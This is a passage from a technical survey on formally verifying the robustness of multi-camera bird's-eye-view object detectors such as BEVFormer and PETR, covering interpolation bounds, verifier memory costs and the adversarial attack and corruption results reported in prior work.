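*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) bounds every pixel as a function of the camera's position and angle. For a flat scene, such as a traffic sign or road marking, an explicit formula maps each pixel in the new view to the point in the original image that supplies its value. The same formula holds for scenes of any shape if the camera only rotates. The method fits linear bounds to sampled values of each pixel, computes a guaranteed limit on how far the true values can violate them,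 and shifts the bounds by that amount. This works because pixel values are interpolated between neighbours and change continuously, unlike the contents of map cells after a splat.

The table shows the share of 100 images per dataset for which Durand and colleagues proved that the label stays the same. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
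| Roll, up to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |

Durand and colleagues certified a network that detects whether a runway is visible on 16% of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and on 1% for rotations of 1°. They interpret the low rates as evidence that the networks are fragile. They may be right, but the pixel bounds also include images that no camera position could produce, so a failed proof does not show that a real view changes the label. The verifier also ran out of time on 178 of the 600 traffic-sign problems.

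The annual verification competition includes MetaRoom, a benchmark for more complex scenes. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, MetaRoom tests whether small convolutional networks with four or six layers still assign an image the same label, out of 20 indoor object classes, when the camera moves. The images have only 32 × 56 pixels. The benchmark's creators projected a dense 3D point cloud of the room from camera positions throughout the allowed range and recorded each pixel's lowest and highest values. The verifier receives only these intervals, so it has to let the pixels vary independently, even though a single number describes the camera's movement.

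The movements in MetaRoom are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025°. That rotation would shift a point 40 metres away by less than 0.2 millimetres, while the map cells in BEVDet are at least 400 millimetres wide. A proof at this scale would provide almost no information about a camera that someone has knocked out of alignment.

Merging discrete cases is also a problem in rendering. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds the images that a moving camera could capture in a scene made of semi-transparent blobs. A pixel's colour depends on which blobs are in front, and uncertain depths allow several orders. Merging these orders makes the bounds far too wide, much as merging map cells lets a feature disappear or be counted twice.

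Statistical methods can handle larger camera movements. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers robot controllers whose camera can rotate by up to 1° about each of three axes and shift by up to 1 millimetre in each of three directions. These limits are 4,000 times the rotation and 100 times the translation in MetaRoom. But the guarantee is probabilistic because the evaluation draws camera positions at random, so some positions within the range may still cause a failure.

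## View transformation by attention and sampling

BEVDet and BEVDepth project each image feature onto the map. In PETR and BEVFormer, a query that stands for an object or a map cell instead collects features from the images. Neither PETR nor BEVFormer predicts depth, so a verifier does not have to multiply depth weights by features. For PETR, it has to bound full attention over all the cameras. For BEVFormer, it has to bound features read at positions that the network computes.

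### Attention over all cameras

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PETR*, attach a 3D position to every image feature and then use ordinary attention.

1. An image backbone turns each camera image into a grid of features $f_j$ at a sixteenth of the image's resolution.
2. For each feature, the network computes the 3D points at 64 depths along the camera ray, with the same geometry as the lift step.
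3. A small perceptron turns the 64 points into one vector $e_j$, the feature's position encoding.
4. Each object query $q$ attends to the features of all cameras at once, with scores
$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot W_K (f_j + e_j)}{\sqrt d}.$$

*FQ-PETR* (2025), a version of PETR for low-precision arithmetic, includes pseudocode for the decoder. In each layer, the object queries attend to one another and then to the image features. The position encoding enters the keys but not the values, so the output for one query is $\sum_j a_j W_V f_j$.

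If the calibration is fixed, the position encodings are constants, and a verifier loses no precision by adding them. It must still handle standard attention, including the products and the softmax. For six images of 1408 × 512 pixels, the softmax runs over 16,896 features. Quantization adds another nonlinear operation, rounding, which is a step function. The verifier must then allow an error of up to half a quantization step wherever the network rounds.

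### Reading at computed positions

Full attention is expensive when the queries are map cells. BEVFormer has 200 × 200 of them, and it uses the deformable attention that Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, developed for ordinary 2D detection. For one attention head and a query $q$ with reference point $p$, the output is

$$\sum_{k} A_k(q)\; W'\, x\big(p + \Delta_k(q)\big).$$

Here $x(\cdot)$ is the value of the feature map at a given position, $\Delta_k$ is the offset of the $k$-th sampling point from the reference point, and $A_k$ is its attention weight. The offsets are linear functions of the query, and nothing limits their size. The weights come from a softmax over scores that are also linear in the query.

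Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, connect this to the map as follows.

1. Each map cell is 0.512 metres wide. The network places four 3D points above and below its centre, at heights from −5 to 3 metres.
2. It projects these points into the camera images. Most cells appear in only one or two images.
3. Around each projected point, each head reads the features at four computed positions and adds them up with the attention weights.
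4. The network adds the results for the four heights and averages over the cameras that see the cell.

The encoder repeats this in six layers. If every projected point lands in exactly one image, a single head makes 40,000 × 4 × 4 = 640,000 reads per layer, before counting the several resolutions of the feature map.

The design is still current: AutoE2E, from 2026, builds its map with BEVFormer v2.

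Deformable attention contains no products of queries and keys, so Ataei's proof of NP-hardness does not apply to it. The difficulty is instead in the sampled value $x(p + \Delta_k)$, because both the sampling position and the features there can change with the image.

### Interpolation between features

A computed position rarely falls exactly on a feature, so the network interpolates. In one dimension, a position $p$ between grid points $i$ and $i+1$ gives

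$$x(p) = (1-t)\,x_i + t\,x_{i+1}, \qquad t = p - i .$$

The interpolation formula changes at every grid point. In two dimensions, it combines four features, with weights such as $(1-s)(1-t)$ for horizontal and vertical distances $s$ and $t$. Each term is then multiplied by the attention weight, which makes it a product of four quantities that may all vary.

For example, a row might hold the features 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, indexed from 0, each of which can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. If the sampling position lies in $[1.4, 1.6]$, the interpolated value ranges from $0.6 \times (-0.1) + 0.4 \times 9.9 = 3.9$, at position 1.4, to 6.1, at 1.6. If the position lies in $[0.9, 3.1]$, the value ranges from −0.1 to 10.1, the same range as if the position could be anywhere in the row.

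These ranges are exact. A verifier that bounds each interpolation weight separately gets wider ranges. The weight of grid point $k$ is $\max(0,\, 1 - |p - k|)$, and the table shows the results of applying interval arithmetic to these weights, for the row above and for a flat row in which every feature is 10 ± 0.1.

| Row | Position | True range | Intervals, weight by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 3.9 to 6.1 | 3.90 to 6.12 |
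| 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.9 to 3.1 | −0.1 to 10.1 | −0.22 to 10.32 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 7.92 to 12.12 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 0 to 32.32 |

The position makes no difference on the flat row, but in the last case intervals allow the weights to sum to anything between 0 and 3.2. As with depth weights, a verifier can avoid this loss by keeping the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

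The kinks at the grid points are harder to avoid. Between positions 1 and 2 of the first row, the result rises by 10 per grid cell, and a line describes it exactly. On $[1.5, 2.5]$, it rises from 5 to 10 and falls back to 5. A linear lower bound is at most 5 at both ends, so it is also at most 5 in the middle, where the function is 10. The best such bound is flat, so it gives later layers no information about the position.

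Positions can become this uncertain quickly. Suppose earlier bounds let each of a query's 256 coordinates move by 0.1, and each coordinate enters the offset with a coefficient of size 0.05. Bounding the coordinates separately gives the offset a range of $256 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 1.28$ grid cells either way, though the actual offset may hardly move. That range touches three or four cells along each axis, so up to 16 different interpolation formulas apply.

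This problem can begin before the view transformation. Li, Wang and colleagues use two backbones, and one is a ResNet-101 with deformable convolutions, which also read features at computed positions. Zhu, Su and colleagues show that deformable convolution is a special case of their attention.

### Comparison with verified image rotation

Verifiers already handle part of this problem for rotated and shifted images. In a rotated image, as in one from a moving camera, each pixel takes its value from a computed position in the original image. If the angle is uncertain, the position is too, and the interpolation formula changes when the position crosses a grid line.

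*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) treats the entire chain from angle to pixel value as one function. Its system, DeepG, fits a line to samples and then shifts it until it is sound, as Durand and colleagues do for camera movements. In one example, the angle $\varphi$ ranges from 0 to $\pi/4$ radians (45°), and linear programming on five samples gives the lower line $1.07 - 0.90\,\varphi$ for one pixel. Between samples, the pixel's value can fall below this line. A search that uses a limit on the function's slope bounds this violation at 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. DeepG lowers the line by both amounts, to $0.97 - 0.90\,\varphi$.

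Balunović and colleagues compared this with bounding the operations one at a time, either with intervals or with linear relaxations designed for addition and multiplication. The table shows the share of images they certified.

| Transformation | Intervals | Linear bounds, step by step | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
| Scaling, up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
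| Shearing, up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Bounding interpolation as a whole is therefore very important, even when the original pixel values are known exactly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) describes geometric transformations as intrinsically much harder to verify than changes to pixel values, and replaces DeepG's single linear bound with a piecewise linear one.

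Super-DeepG, the newest version of the method, is much faster. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's linear programs and step-by-step search with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations of up to ±30° on MNIST, split into 1° pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% of images in 0.40 seconds each. DeepG also certified 98% but took 211 seconds per image, though it ran on an ordinary processor. Wider pieces reduce precision, and with 6° pieces both tools certified 86%. The piecewise linear method certified 91% with 6° pieces, but took 28.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.14 for Super-DeepG.

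These results differ from deformable attention in two ways. First, a single angle determines the position of every pixel in a rotated image, so a verifier can split the range of angles into small pieces. In deformable attention, every read has its own offset, which depends on a query with hundreds of coordinates. Second, the positions in a rotated image do not depend on its content. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, use this to compute positions and interpolation weights once and apply them to any number of images. Their verifier was the first to verify the geometric robustness of a driving network. In deformable attention, the positions do depend on the image, because the queries do.

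The uncertainty of the features is easier to handle. Interpolation weights are never negative, so raising a feature never lowers the result. At any position, the lowest possible result is therefore the interpolation of the features' lower bounds, and the highest is the interpolation of their upper bounds. A verifier could run DeepG's method on these two known grids, with the two coordinates of the offset in place of the angle. For the row 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and the position range $[1.4, 1.6]$, the two grids give the exact bounds, 3.9 and 6.1. Nobody appears to have tried this. The approach keeps the relation between the result and the offset, but its weakness is that it drops the relation between the features and the pixels.

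A rough estimate suggests that computing time would be tolerable. For translations of up to one pixel in each direction on MNIST, Cohen and colleagues split the range into 100 squares, each 0.2 pixels wide, which requires bounds for 78,400 combinations of pixel and square. The whole certification took 1.34 seconds per image. At the same rate, the 640,000 reads of one BEVFormer head in one layer would take about 11 seconds if each position varied by no more than a fifth of a grid cell. Making the earlier bounds tight enough to meet that condition is harder.

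### Fixed queries in the first layer

The first layer of these networks may be much easier to verify than the rest. This is an inference from how the networks work, and no published experiment appears to have tested it.

PETR computes its initial object queries from learned anchor points, so they are the same for every image. In the first decoder layer, the queries attend to one another before they attend to the image features. They are still constant when they attend to the image features, so Ataei's algorithm for fixed queries applies. Its bound is sound but may be loose, because neighbouring features share pixels.

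Deformable attention benefits even more. If the query is constant, so are the offsets and the attention weights, and the network reads fixed positions with fixed weights. For example, suppose a head reads the row 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 at position 1.5 with weight 0.7 and at position 3 with weight 0.3. Its output is

$$0.7\,(0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2) + 0.3\,x_3 = 0.35\,x_1 + 0.35\,x_2 + 0.3\,x_3 .$$

This is an ordinary weighted sum, which linear relaxations and zonotopes handle exactly, including any pixels that the features share. In BEVFormer's first encoder layer, the whole step from image features to map cells is linear if no earlier frame is involved. The same applies to the first layer of a detection head that reads the finished map with learned object queries.

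The advantage is lost after the first layer, because that layer adds image features to each query and so makes the second layer's queries depend on the image. In PETR, queries and keys then both vary, which is the case that can be NP-hard. In BEVFormer, the sampling positions begin to vary with the image.

Two of the variants that Li, Wang and colleagues trained for comparison show roughly how much accuracy would be lost by keeping the step from image to map linear. In one, they removed the predicted offsets and weights, so that every map cell reads only at its projected points. The step is then linear in every layer, whatever values the queries take, although the attention among map cells remains nonlinear. In a comparison without memory of earlier frames, this change lowered mean average precision from 37.5 to 35.1 out of 100. In the other variant, they kept deformable attention but used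 one encoder layer instead of six. With memory, this lowered precision from 41.6 to 39.6, and a loss of this size may be acceptable to someone who needs proofs.

### Uncertain calibration

Calibration errors cause fewer jumps in these networks than in a lift-splat network, where a small rotation can move a whole feature into the next map cell. In BEVFormer, a small rotation moves the projected points, and interpolation makes the sampled features change continuously with the points' positions. In PETR, the same rotation changes the position encodings, which are also continuous functions of the calibration. A verifier could bound both effects with the tools used for other smooth or piecewise smooth functions.

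One jump remains in BEVFormer, at the edges of the images, because the network divides by the number of cameras that see a map cell. If two cameras contribute 8 and 2, the cell receives their average, 5. If a slightly different angle takes the cell out of the second camera's view, the cell's value jumps from 5 to 8.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured how random errors in camera placement affect the nuScenes detection score, which combines precision with errors in position, size and speed. At the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of 2° for each rotation, the score fell by 15.2% for the version without memory, by 17.3% when the network read only at the projected points, and by 4.0% with attention over all positions in the selected images. Full attention was less accurate without noise, but at this noise level it scored 38.8, slightly higher than the 38.0 of the version without memory.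 The variant that reads only at the projected points, whose view transformation is easiest to bound, was thus the most sensitive to calibration errors in these tests.

### Memory across frames

BEVFormer uses the map $B_{t-1}$ from the previous time step to build the new one. It first shifts and rotates the old map to compensate for the vehicle's motion. In every encoder layer, each map cell then uses deformable attention to read from the current queries and the aligned old map before it reads from the images. The network computes the sampling offsets for the first of these two reads from both the query and the old map.

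If the vehicle's motion is known exactly, aligning the old map means interpolating at fixed positions, which is linear. If the motion is uncertain, the positions vary as well as the features. A 10-centimetre error is about a fifth of a map cell, enough to change a reading at an isolated peak of 10 by about 2. A developer could avoid this dependence by leaving out the alignment, which lowered precision only from 41.6 to 41.0.

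The old map also makes the queries variable. If the earlier images can vary, so can the old map, and the queries already depend on it when they reach the image features in the first layer. A verifier can make the first layer linear again by treating the old map as a constant, but the proof then covers only changes to the current images. The first frame of a sequence has no old map, so the network uses a second copy of the queries instead.

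Letting every frame vary creates a feedback loop. As a simple model, suppose the verifier's bounds multiply the uncertainty of the old map by a factor $a$ and the new images add 0.1, so that the half-width of each map value follows

$$w_t = a\,w_{t-1} + 0.1 .$$

With $a = 0.5$, the half-width never exceeds 0.2. With $a = 1.5$, it reaches 11 after ten frames and 2.2 million after forty, the length of a nuScenes scene at two frames per second. The factor $a$ depends on the verifier as much as on the network. Even if a network discards half of its old map at each step, loose bounds can still grow by half, as they do when interval arithmetic is applied to some residual connections. Layer normalization eventually stops the growth, but with 256 channels the limit is about 16 in either direction before scaling, which is too wide to be useful. Unrolled over forty frames, the network has 240 encoder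 layers in sequence.

No published study appears to have measured this growth on a BEV network. A network can be designed to avoid it. AutoE2E computes eight maps separately, stacks them and merges them once, so the bounds of one map do not feed into the next.

Removing memory altogether would hurt performance. Adding memory to the version of BEVFormer that uses only current images raised its precision from 37.5 to 41.6 and cut its average error in estimated speed from 0.80 to 0.39 metres per second. Xie and colleagues also found that extensive use of earlier frames makes BEV networks considerably more robust to natural disturbances, such as the snow, motion blur, failed cameras and lost frames in their benchmark. Memory therefore seems to improve robustness in tests, although it makes robustness harder to prove.

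### Reference points that move

In BEVFormer's encoder, the reference points depend only on the map grid and the calibration. Other designs let the network move them. Zhu, Su and colleagues describe a decoder in which every layer corrects the box predicted by the layer before. For the horizontal centre $b$, expressed as a fraction of the image width, the update is

$$b^{(d)} = \sigma\big(\Delta^{(d)} + \sigma^{-1}(b^{(d-1)})\big),$$

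where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The new centre becomes the next layer's reference point, and the network multiplies the next sampling offsets by the size of the box. An uncertain box therefore makes the next position uncertain in two ways, one of which is another product.

The uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer. Suppose a decoder of this kind works on a map 200 cells wide, an object is at the centre of the map, and each correction $\Delta^{(d)}$ can vary by 0.05. After one layer, the object's estimated centre can be off by 2.5 cells. If each layer is bounded independently, the variations add up to 0.3 after six layers, and the estimate can be off by about 15 cells, or 7.6 metres on BEVFormer's map. The last layer could then read from almost anywhere around the object.

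In a detector that works without a bird's-eye-view map, such as DETR3D, the network projects 3D reference points into the images, which involves dividing by depth. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 metres to the side at a depth of 10 metres appears 200 pixels from the image centre. If the sideways distance lies between 1.5 and 2.5 metres and the depth between 8 and 12, the point can appear anywhere from 125 to 313 pixels from the centre. On a feature map at a sixteenth of the image resolution, this range spans almost 12 grid cells.

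PETR avoids the problem because its head predicts each box relative to a fixed anchor point, and the decoder does not use the prediction to determine where it attends next. In the 2D detector of Zhu, Su and colleagues, correcting predictions from layer to layer raised average precision from 43.8 to 45.4, so giving up these corrections lowers precision, but not by much.

### Choosing the highest scores

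Detectors often keep only the candidates with the highest scores. BEVFormer's head starts from 900 object queries and returns the 300 boxes with the highest confidence. Because this selection is the last step, a verifier can handle it by counting the boxes that could outscore or tie with a given box. The box is certain to be kept if fewer than 300 others have an upper bound on their score that is at least as high as its own lower bound.

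Selection in the middle of a network is much harder to verify. In a two-stage variant by Zhu, Su and colleagues, every position in the feature map proposes a box, and the highest-scoring proposals become the decoder's object queries. If two proposals have scores of 0.51 and 0.49 and each can change by 0.02, either could take the last place. When they swap, the query switches from one object to another. With 20 uncertain proposals for 10 places, there are 184,756 possible selections. A verifier can check them one by one or merge them into one set of queries that covers them all, but the merged set may be too large for it to prove anything. Queries chosen this way also depend on the image from the start, so the first decoder layer loses its advantage.

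An exact encoding exists in principle. The sorting constraints that Liao and colleagues used for sparsemax could sort the scores, but 900 candidates would need 810,000 binary variables.

### Support in verification software

auto_LiRPA, the library that computes linear bounds for α,β-CROWN, works on general computation graphs written in PyTorch, so it is not limited to a fixed list of architectures. It does need a bounding rule for each operator in the graph. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, users who need an unsupported operator have to define it in a form that the library can recognise, write a class with its bounding rules, and link the operator's name to that class. The programming is modest. The mathematics is the user's responsibility, and a mistake there would make every later proof unsound.

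Cohen and colleagues took this approach with a custom operator that forms the first layer of the network. It takes the range of angles as input and passes linear bounds on the pixels to the remaining layers. The operator covers a known image under an uncertain transformation. All its published applications are to classifiers, and Cohen and colleagues name object detection as the next step.

A user could also build interpolation from simpler operations, since $\max(0,\,1-|p-k|)$ needs only subtraction, an absolute value and a maximum, but results on image rotation suggest that the bounds would be loose. The verifier of Yang and colleagues uses intervals to bound each of these operations separately. On a CIFAR-10 network not trained for this verifier, it certified at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10° either way, even with the range split into pieces of two millionths of a degree.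 Super-DeepG certified 65% with pieces of 1°. There appears to be no published bounding rule of comparable precision for deformable attention, where the features vary as well.

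## How far verified transformers are from bird's-eye-view networks

Ladner and colleagues describe the two vision transformers used in the annual verification competition, which classify 32 × 32 colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One has two transformer layers and cuts each image into 4 patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads. Their developers deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, and trained them mainly on attacked images. They classify about 60% of clean images correctly. The verification task allows every pixel value to change by one brightness step.

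### Sizes

Six colour cameras with 1600 × 900 pixels deliver

$$6 \times 1600 \times 900 \times 3 = 25{,}920{,}000$$

values at each moment. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the factor is about 8,400. BEVDet's smaller versions read images of 704 × 256 pixels, which gives 3,244,032 values and a factor of 1,056.

The table compares the larger of the two benchmark networks with one version each of PETR and BEVFormer. It assumes eight attention heads for both BEV networks, and 900 object queries and six layers for PETR. These are common settings for such detectors.

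| | Benchmark transformer | PETR | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 3,072 | 12,976,128 | 25,920,000 |
| Network before the attention layers | patch embedding | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
| Queries | 16 | 900 | 40,000 |
| Positions per query and head | 16 | 16,896 | 16 per image |
| Scores or reads per layer | 768 | 122 million | 5.1 million |
| Attention layers | 3 | 6 | 6, plus a detection head |
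| Normalization | batch | layer | layer |
| Sampling at computed positions | no | no | yes |

The gap in depth is wider than the row for attention layers shows. Each of BEVFormer's six encoder layers applies attention twice, once to the previous map and once to the images, so there are 12 attention steps before the detection head. The image backbone adds more layers before these steps. A ResNet-101 has 101 layers with weights, compared with 21 (19 convolutional and 2 linear) in the larger network of the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark.

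The number of parameters is a much smaller obstacle. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists 38.1 million for this version of PETR, 48.2 million for a BEVDet with a ResNet-50 and 69.1 million for BEVFormer. The competition has a benchmark that uses VGG-16, a convolutional classifier with 138 million parameters, and lets between one and all 150,528 input values vary. The tools may not be able to solve its hardest cases, but they accept a network with twice as many parameters as BEVFormer.

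The competition also includes a small object detector, a cut-down YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. The property to verify is that at least one predicted box still detects the same object with enough confidence. This is close to what a driving detector would need, but the network takes only one small image and has no map.

### Memory for one layer

One layer of the benchmark network has 3 × 16 × 16 = 768 attention scores, so a verifier that stores two linear functions of the pixels for each score needs 19 megabytes for that layer.

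In PETR, every object query attends to 16,896 image features. With 900 queries and eight heads, that makes 122 million scores per layer. The two functions for a single score take

$$2 \times 12{,}976{,}128 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 104 \text{ megabytes},$$

and the whole layer takes 12.6 petabytes, about 500,000 times the memory of the competition's largest graphics processor.

BEVFormer has fewer attention scores and more pixels. One head samples 640,000 positions per layer at a single feature resolution, so eight heads sample 5.12 million. From the second layer on, each attention weight depends on the images, and the two functions that bound it take 207 megabytes. The attention weights of one layer therefore need about 1.1 petabytes. Bounding the two coordinates of each sampling position as well triples the total.

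A verifier doesn't have to store all this. Plain intervals for PETR's 122 million scores take less than a gigabyte but are much looser. A backward method needs only 52 megabytes for one bound, but it has to make two passes per score. At a thousand passes per second, which is optimistic for six large images, one layer would take 2.8 days. Bounding only the queries and keys this way, then multiplying their ranges, would cut the time to about two and a half hours but lose the relation between each query and each key.

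### Why one overall ratio would mislead

PETR has 4,224 times as many inputs as the benchmark network and 158,400 times as many scores per layer. How much more memory it takes to verify PETR depends on the method. A verifier that stores every score as a function of every pixel needs about 670 million times as much, which is the product of the two ratios. A verifier that stores intervals needs 158,400 times as much, and one backward pass needs 4,224 times as much.

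The product also ranks networks badly. BEVDet has no attention scores in its view transformation, so its distance by this measure would be zero. BEVFormer would rank closer to verified transformers than PETR, although it has the extra difficulty of sampling at computed positions. The product also leaves out layer normalization, which has no ratio.

Size also does not determine how robust a network actually is. Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet on images of 1408 × 512 pixels, which quadrupled the number of inputs. Under a ten-iteration attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step, this version had a nuScenes detection score of 10.8 out of 100, compared with 6.8 for the original. A tighter verifier might therefore be able to prove more about the larger version.

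### What attacks rule out

A successful attack rules out a robustness proof at its radius and at every larger one. If a change of one brightness step hides a pedestrian, more memory or tighter bounds cannot help a verifier prove the network robust to that change.

Zhu and colleagues attacked seven detectors on the nuScenes validation set, using either one or ten gradient steps and radii from 0.1 to 8 brightness steps. The table gives the mean average precision, out of 100, of the five camera-only detectors under the ten-step attack.

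| Detector | Clean | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (no map, no transformer) | 29.8 | 25.4 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| BEVDet | 29.2 | 17.2 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| BEVDepth | 33.2 | 21.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| DETR3D | 34.7 | 19.5 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| BEVFormer | 37.0 | 15.7 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The paper's text gives 6.3 for BEVFormer under the ten-step attack at one brightness step, but its full tables list 6.3 under the one-step attack and 1.6 under the ten-step attack. The 1.6 is probably right, because it falls between the neighbouring values of 4.1 and 0.7.

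These numbers don't translate directly into a share of objects without a certificate, because average precision also falls when a detector reports objects that aren't there. Zhu and colleagues saw many such false detections when they attacked BEVFormer. An attack could leave a real car's box in place while adding false boxes around it. It might then still be possible to prove that the car stays detected, but it would be impossible to prove that nothing is detected on the empty road.

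At the smallest radius, 0.1, the original is the only image in the box with whole-number brightness values, so an 8-bit camera could not produce the attacked image. The attack still rules out the usual certificate, because that certificate also covers fractional values.

A failed attack gives much less information. Under the one-step attack, BEVFormer's precision was 5.4 at a radius of 2 but 6.6 at a radius of 8, because the attack overshot. The larger box contains the smaller one, so the true worst-case precision cannot be higher at a radius of 8.

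Xie, Li and colleagues used a radius of 5, apparently also in brightness steps, and attacked one camera at a time. They varied the number of gradient steps from 1 to 50 and averaged the results. When the attack targeted the object's class, precision was 6.2 for BEVFormer without memory, 5.6 for PETR and 3.8 for BEVDet. All three score between about 30 and 35 on clean images, though the clean figures come from the full validation set and the attacked ones from a small subset. Each gradient step moved a pixel by only 0.1, so the shorter attacks could cover only a small part of the allowed range, and the averages probably understate the damage. A stronger ten-step attack reduced PETR's precision to 0.9.

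Zhu and colleagues conclude that BEV models are more vulnerable. Xie, Li and colleagues find no clear difference when the attack targets the object's class, and an advantage for BEV models when it targets the object's position. Part of this apparent disagreement comes from how they classify the models. Xie, Li and colleagues count DETR3D, one of the more robust networks in their study, as a BEV model, while Zhu and colleagues count it as a non-BEV model.

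### Patches, objects and earlier frames

Zhu and colleagues also put a coloured patch on every object and optimised it separately for each frame. Patches covering 1% of each object's bounding box cut BEVFormer's precision from 37.0 to 12.7, and patches covering 10% cut it to 2.1. A single pattern for each object class, which an attacker could prepare in advance, reduced precision only to 33.2 at 1% coverage, but to 8.1 at 10%.

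More recent attacks keep the altered object consistent in three dimensions. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, inserted a digital traffic cone into nuScenes recordings and changed only its colours, by at most 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. BEVFormer's average score for the cone fell from 0.79 to 0.10. In 85% of the placements where BEVFormer had detected the original cone, the score dropped below the threshold of 0.3. For those placements, it is impossible to prove that the cone stays detected under all colour changes of this size. The attack weakened with distance and angle, leaving an average score of 0.60 at 10 metres. Cui and colleagues have not yet tested a physical cone. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) similarly optimises the paint of whole vehicles against the map features.

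Earlier frames can weaken or strengthen an attack, depending on whether they are altered too. When Cui and colleagues altered the cone only in the current frame, its average score was 0.24, compared with 0.10 when they also altered it in earlier frames. Xie, Li and colleagues found that unaltered earlier frames made BEVDepth and BEVDet more robust. A proof that treats the old map as a constant therefore does not cover the more damaging attack.

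Xie, Li and colleagues also measured how far a continuous attack moved BEVFormer's map features from their clean values. The error rose from 0.11 in the first frame to 0.27 in the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh, so it seems to level off. If a verifier's bounds on this network kept growing from frame to frame, the cause would probably be the verifier's imprecision, although an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

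### Changes outside the pixel box

Weather and broken cameras change images by far more than one brightness step. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2023) simulated eight such disturbances in *RoboBEV*, at three levels of severity. The table shows what share of its clean nuScenes detection score each network kept, averaged over the three levels. The figures come from their extended benchmark.

| Disturbance | PETR | BEVFormer | BEVDet |
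|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 78% | 81% | 68% |
| Fog | 78% | 79% | 65% |
| Fewer colour levels | 67% | 68% | 64% |
| Failed cameras | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| Lost frames | 59% | 58% | 51% |
| Motion blur | 63% | 52% | 55% |
| Darkness | 43% | 49% | 29% |
| Snow | 39% | 36% | 17% |

Making the pixel box larger would not solve this. The mildest brightness setting adds 0.2 to a pixel's brightness, which for a grey pixel is 51 steps. A box of that radius would contain the brighter image, but it would also contain every attack in the table from Zhu and colleagues, and those attacks leave almost none of the score at 8 steps. BEVFormer keeps 81% of its score in bright light, so there may well be some robustness to brightness to prove, but the proof has to describe the change in brightness itself.

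Some camera failures hardly need a verifier. Six cameras can fail in 63 combinations, and if a failed camera always delivers a black image, running the network 63 times checks them all for one scene. Each combination needs its own proof only if the images from the working cameras may also vary.

The simulated disturbances are also milder than they could be, because Xie, Kong and colleagues did not search for the worst version of each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, did. They described each image's change by a few numbers:

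- four for stretching and shifting it, by up to 10%
- three for hue, saturation and brightness
- two for the angle and direction of motion blur

With six cameras, this gives 24, 18 or 12 numbers. The search looks for the most damaging combination using only the network's outputs, with at most 2,500 runs.

For BEVFormer without memory, precision on a small test set fell from 31.9 to 18.7 with colour changes, 18.0 with blur, and 13.1 with stretching and shifting. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller BEVFormer with memory on the full validation set, where its precision on unaltered images was 37.0. Random stretching and shifting lowered this to 25.8. A change found by search lowered it to 18.1, although they optimised that change on only 5% of the frames and reused it on the rest.

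BEVDet's precision fell to exactly zero for all three kinds of change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the data augmentation used in its training is responsible. The result is surprising because BEVDet kept more than half of its score under simulated blur, and even Zhu and colleagues' strongest pixel attack left its precision slightly above zero. A fault in the test setup could also explain the result.

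The search could become a proof if it had a guaranteed limit on how fast the output changes, but it uses only the slopes it has observed, and the true maximum may be higher. Even with such a limit, testing every combination of only three values for each of 24 numbers would take 282 billion runs.

### The search for an existing proof

On 6 December 2026, a search of preprints from 2024 onward for a deterministic proof about a complete BEV network returned eight papers, but none contained such a proof. This single search could have missed papers that use different terms, and it did not cover company websites or news, so an industrial result could exist. The competition's benchmarks do not appear to include a BEV network either.

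The closest verification work is on controllers and pose estimators that use a single camera. It is relevant to narrowing the gap between verified transformers and bird's-eye-view networks because it avoids the pixel box, which lets each pixel vary independently within a fixed range.

### Fewer uncertain quantities

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) map a system's state to the images its camera could capture, with guaranteed bounds. A verifier can then vary the state instead of the pixels. The competition takes a similar approach in a benchmark whose image generator has only five inputs.

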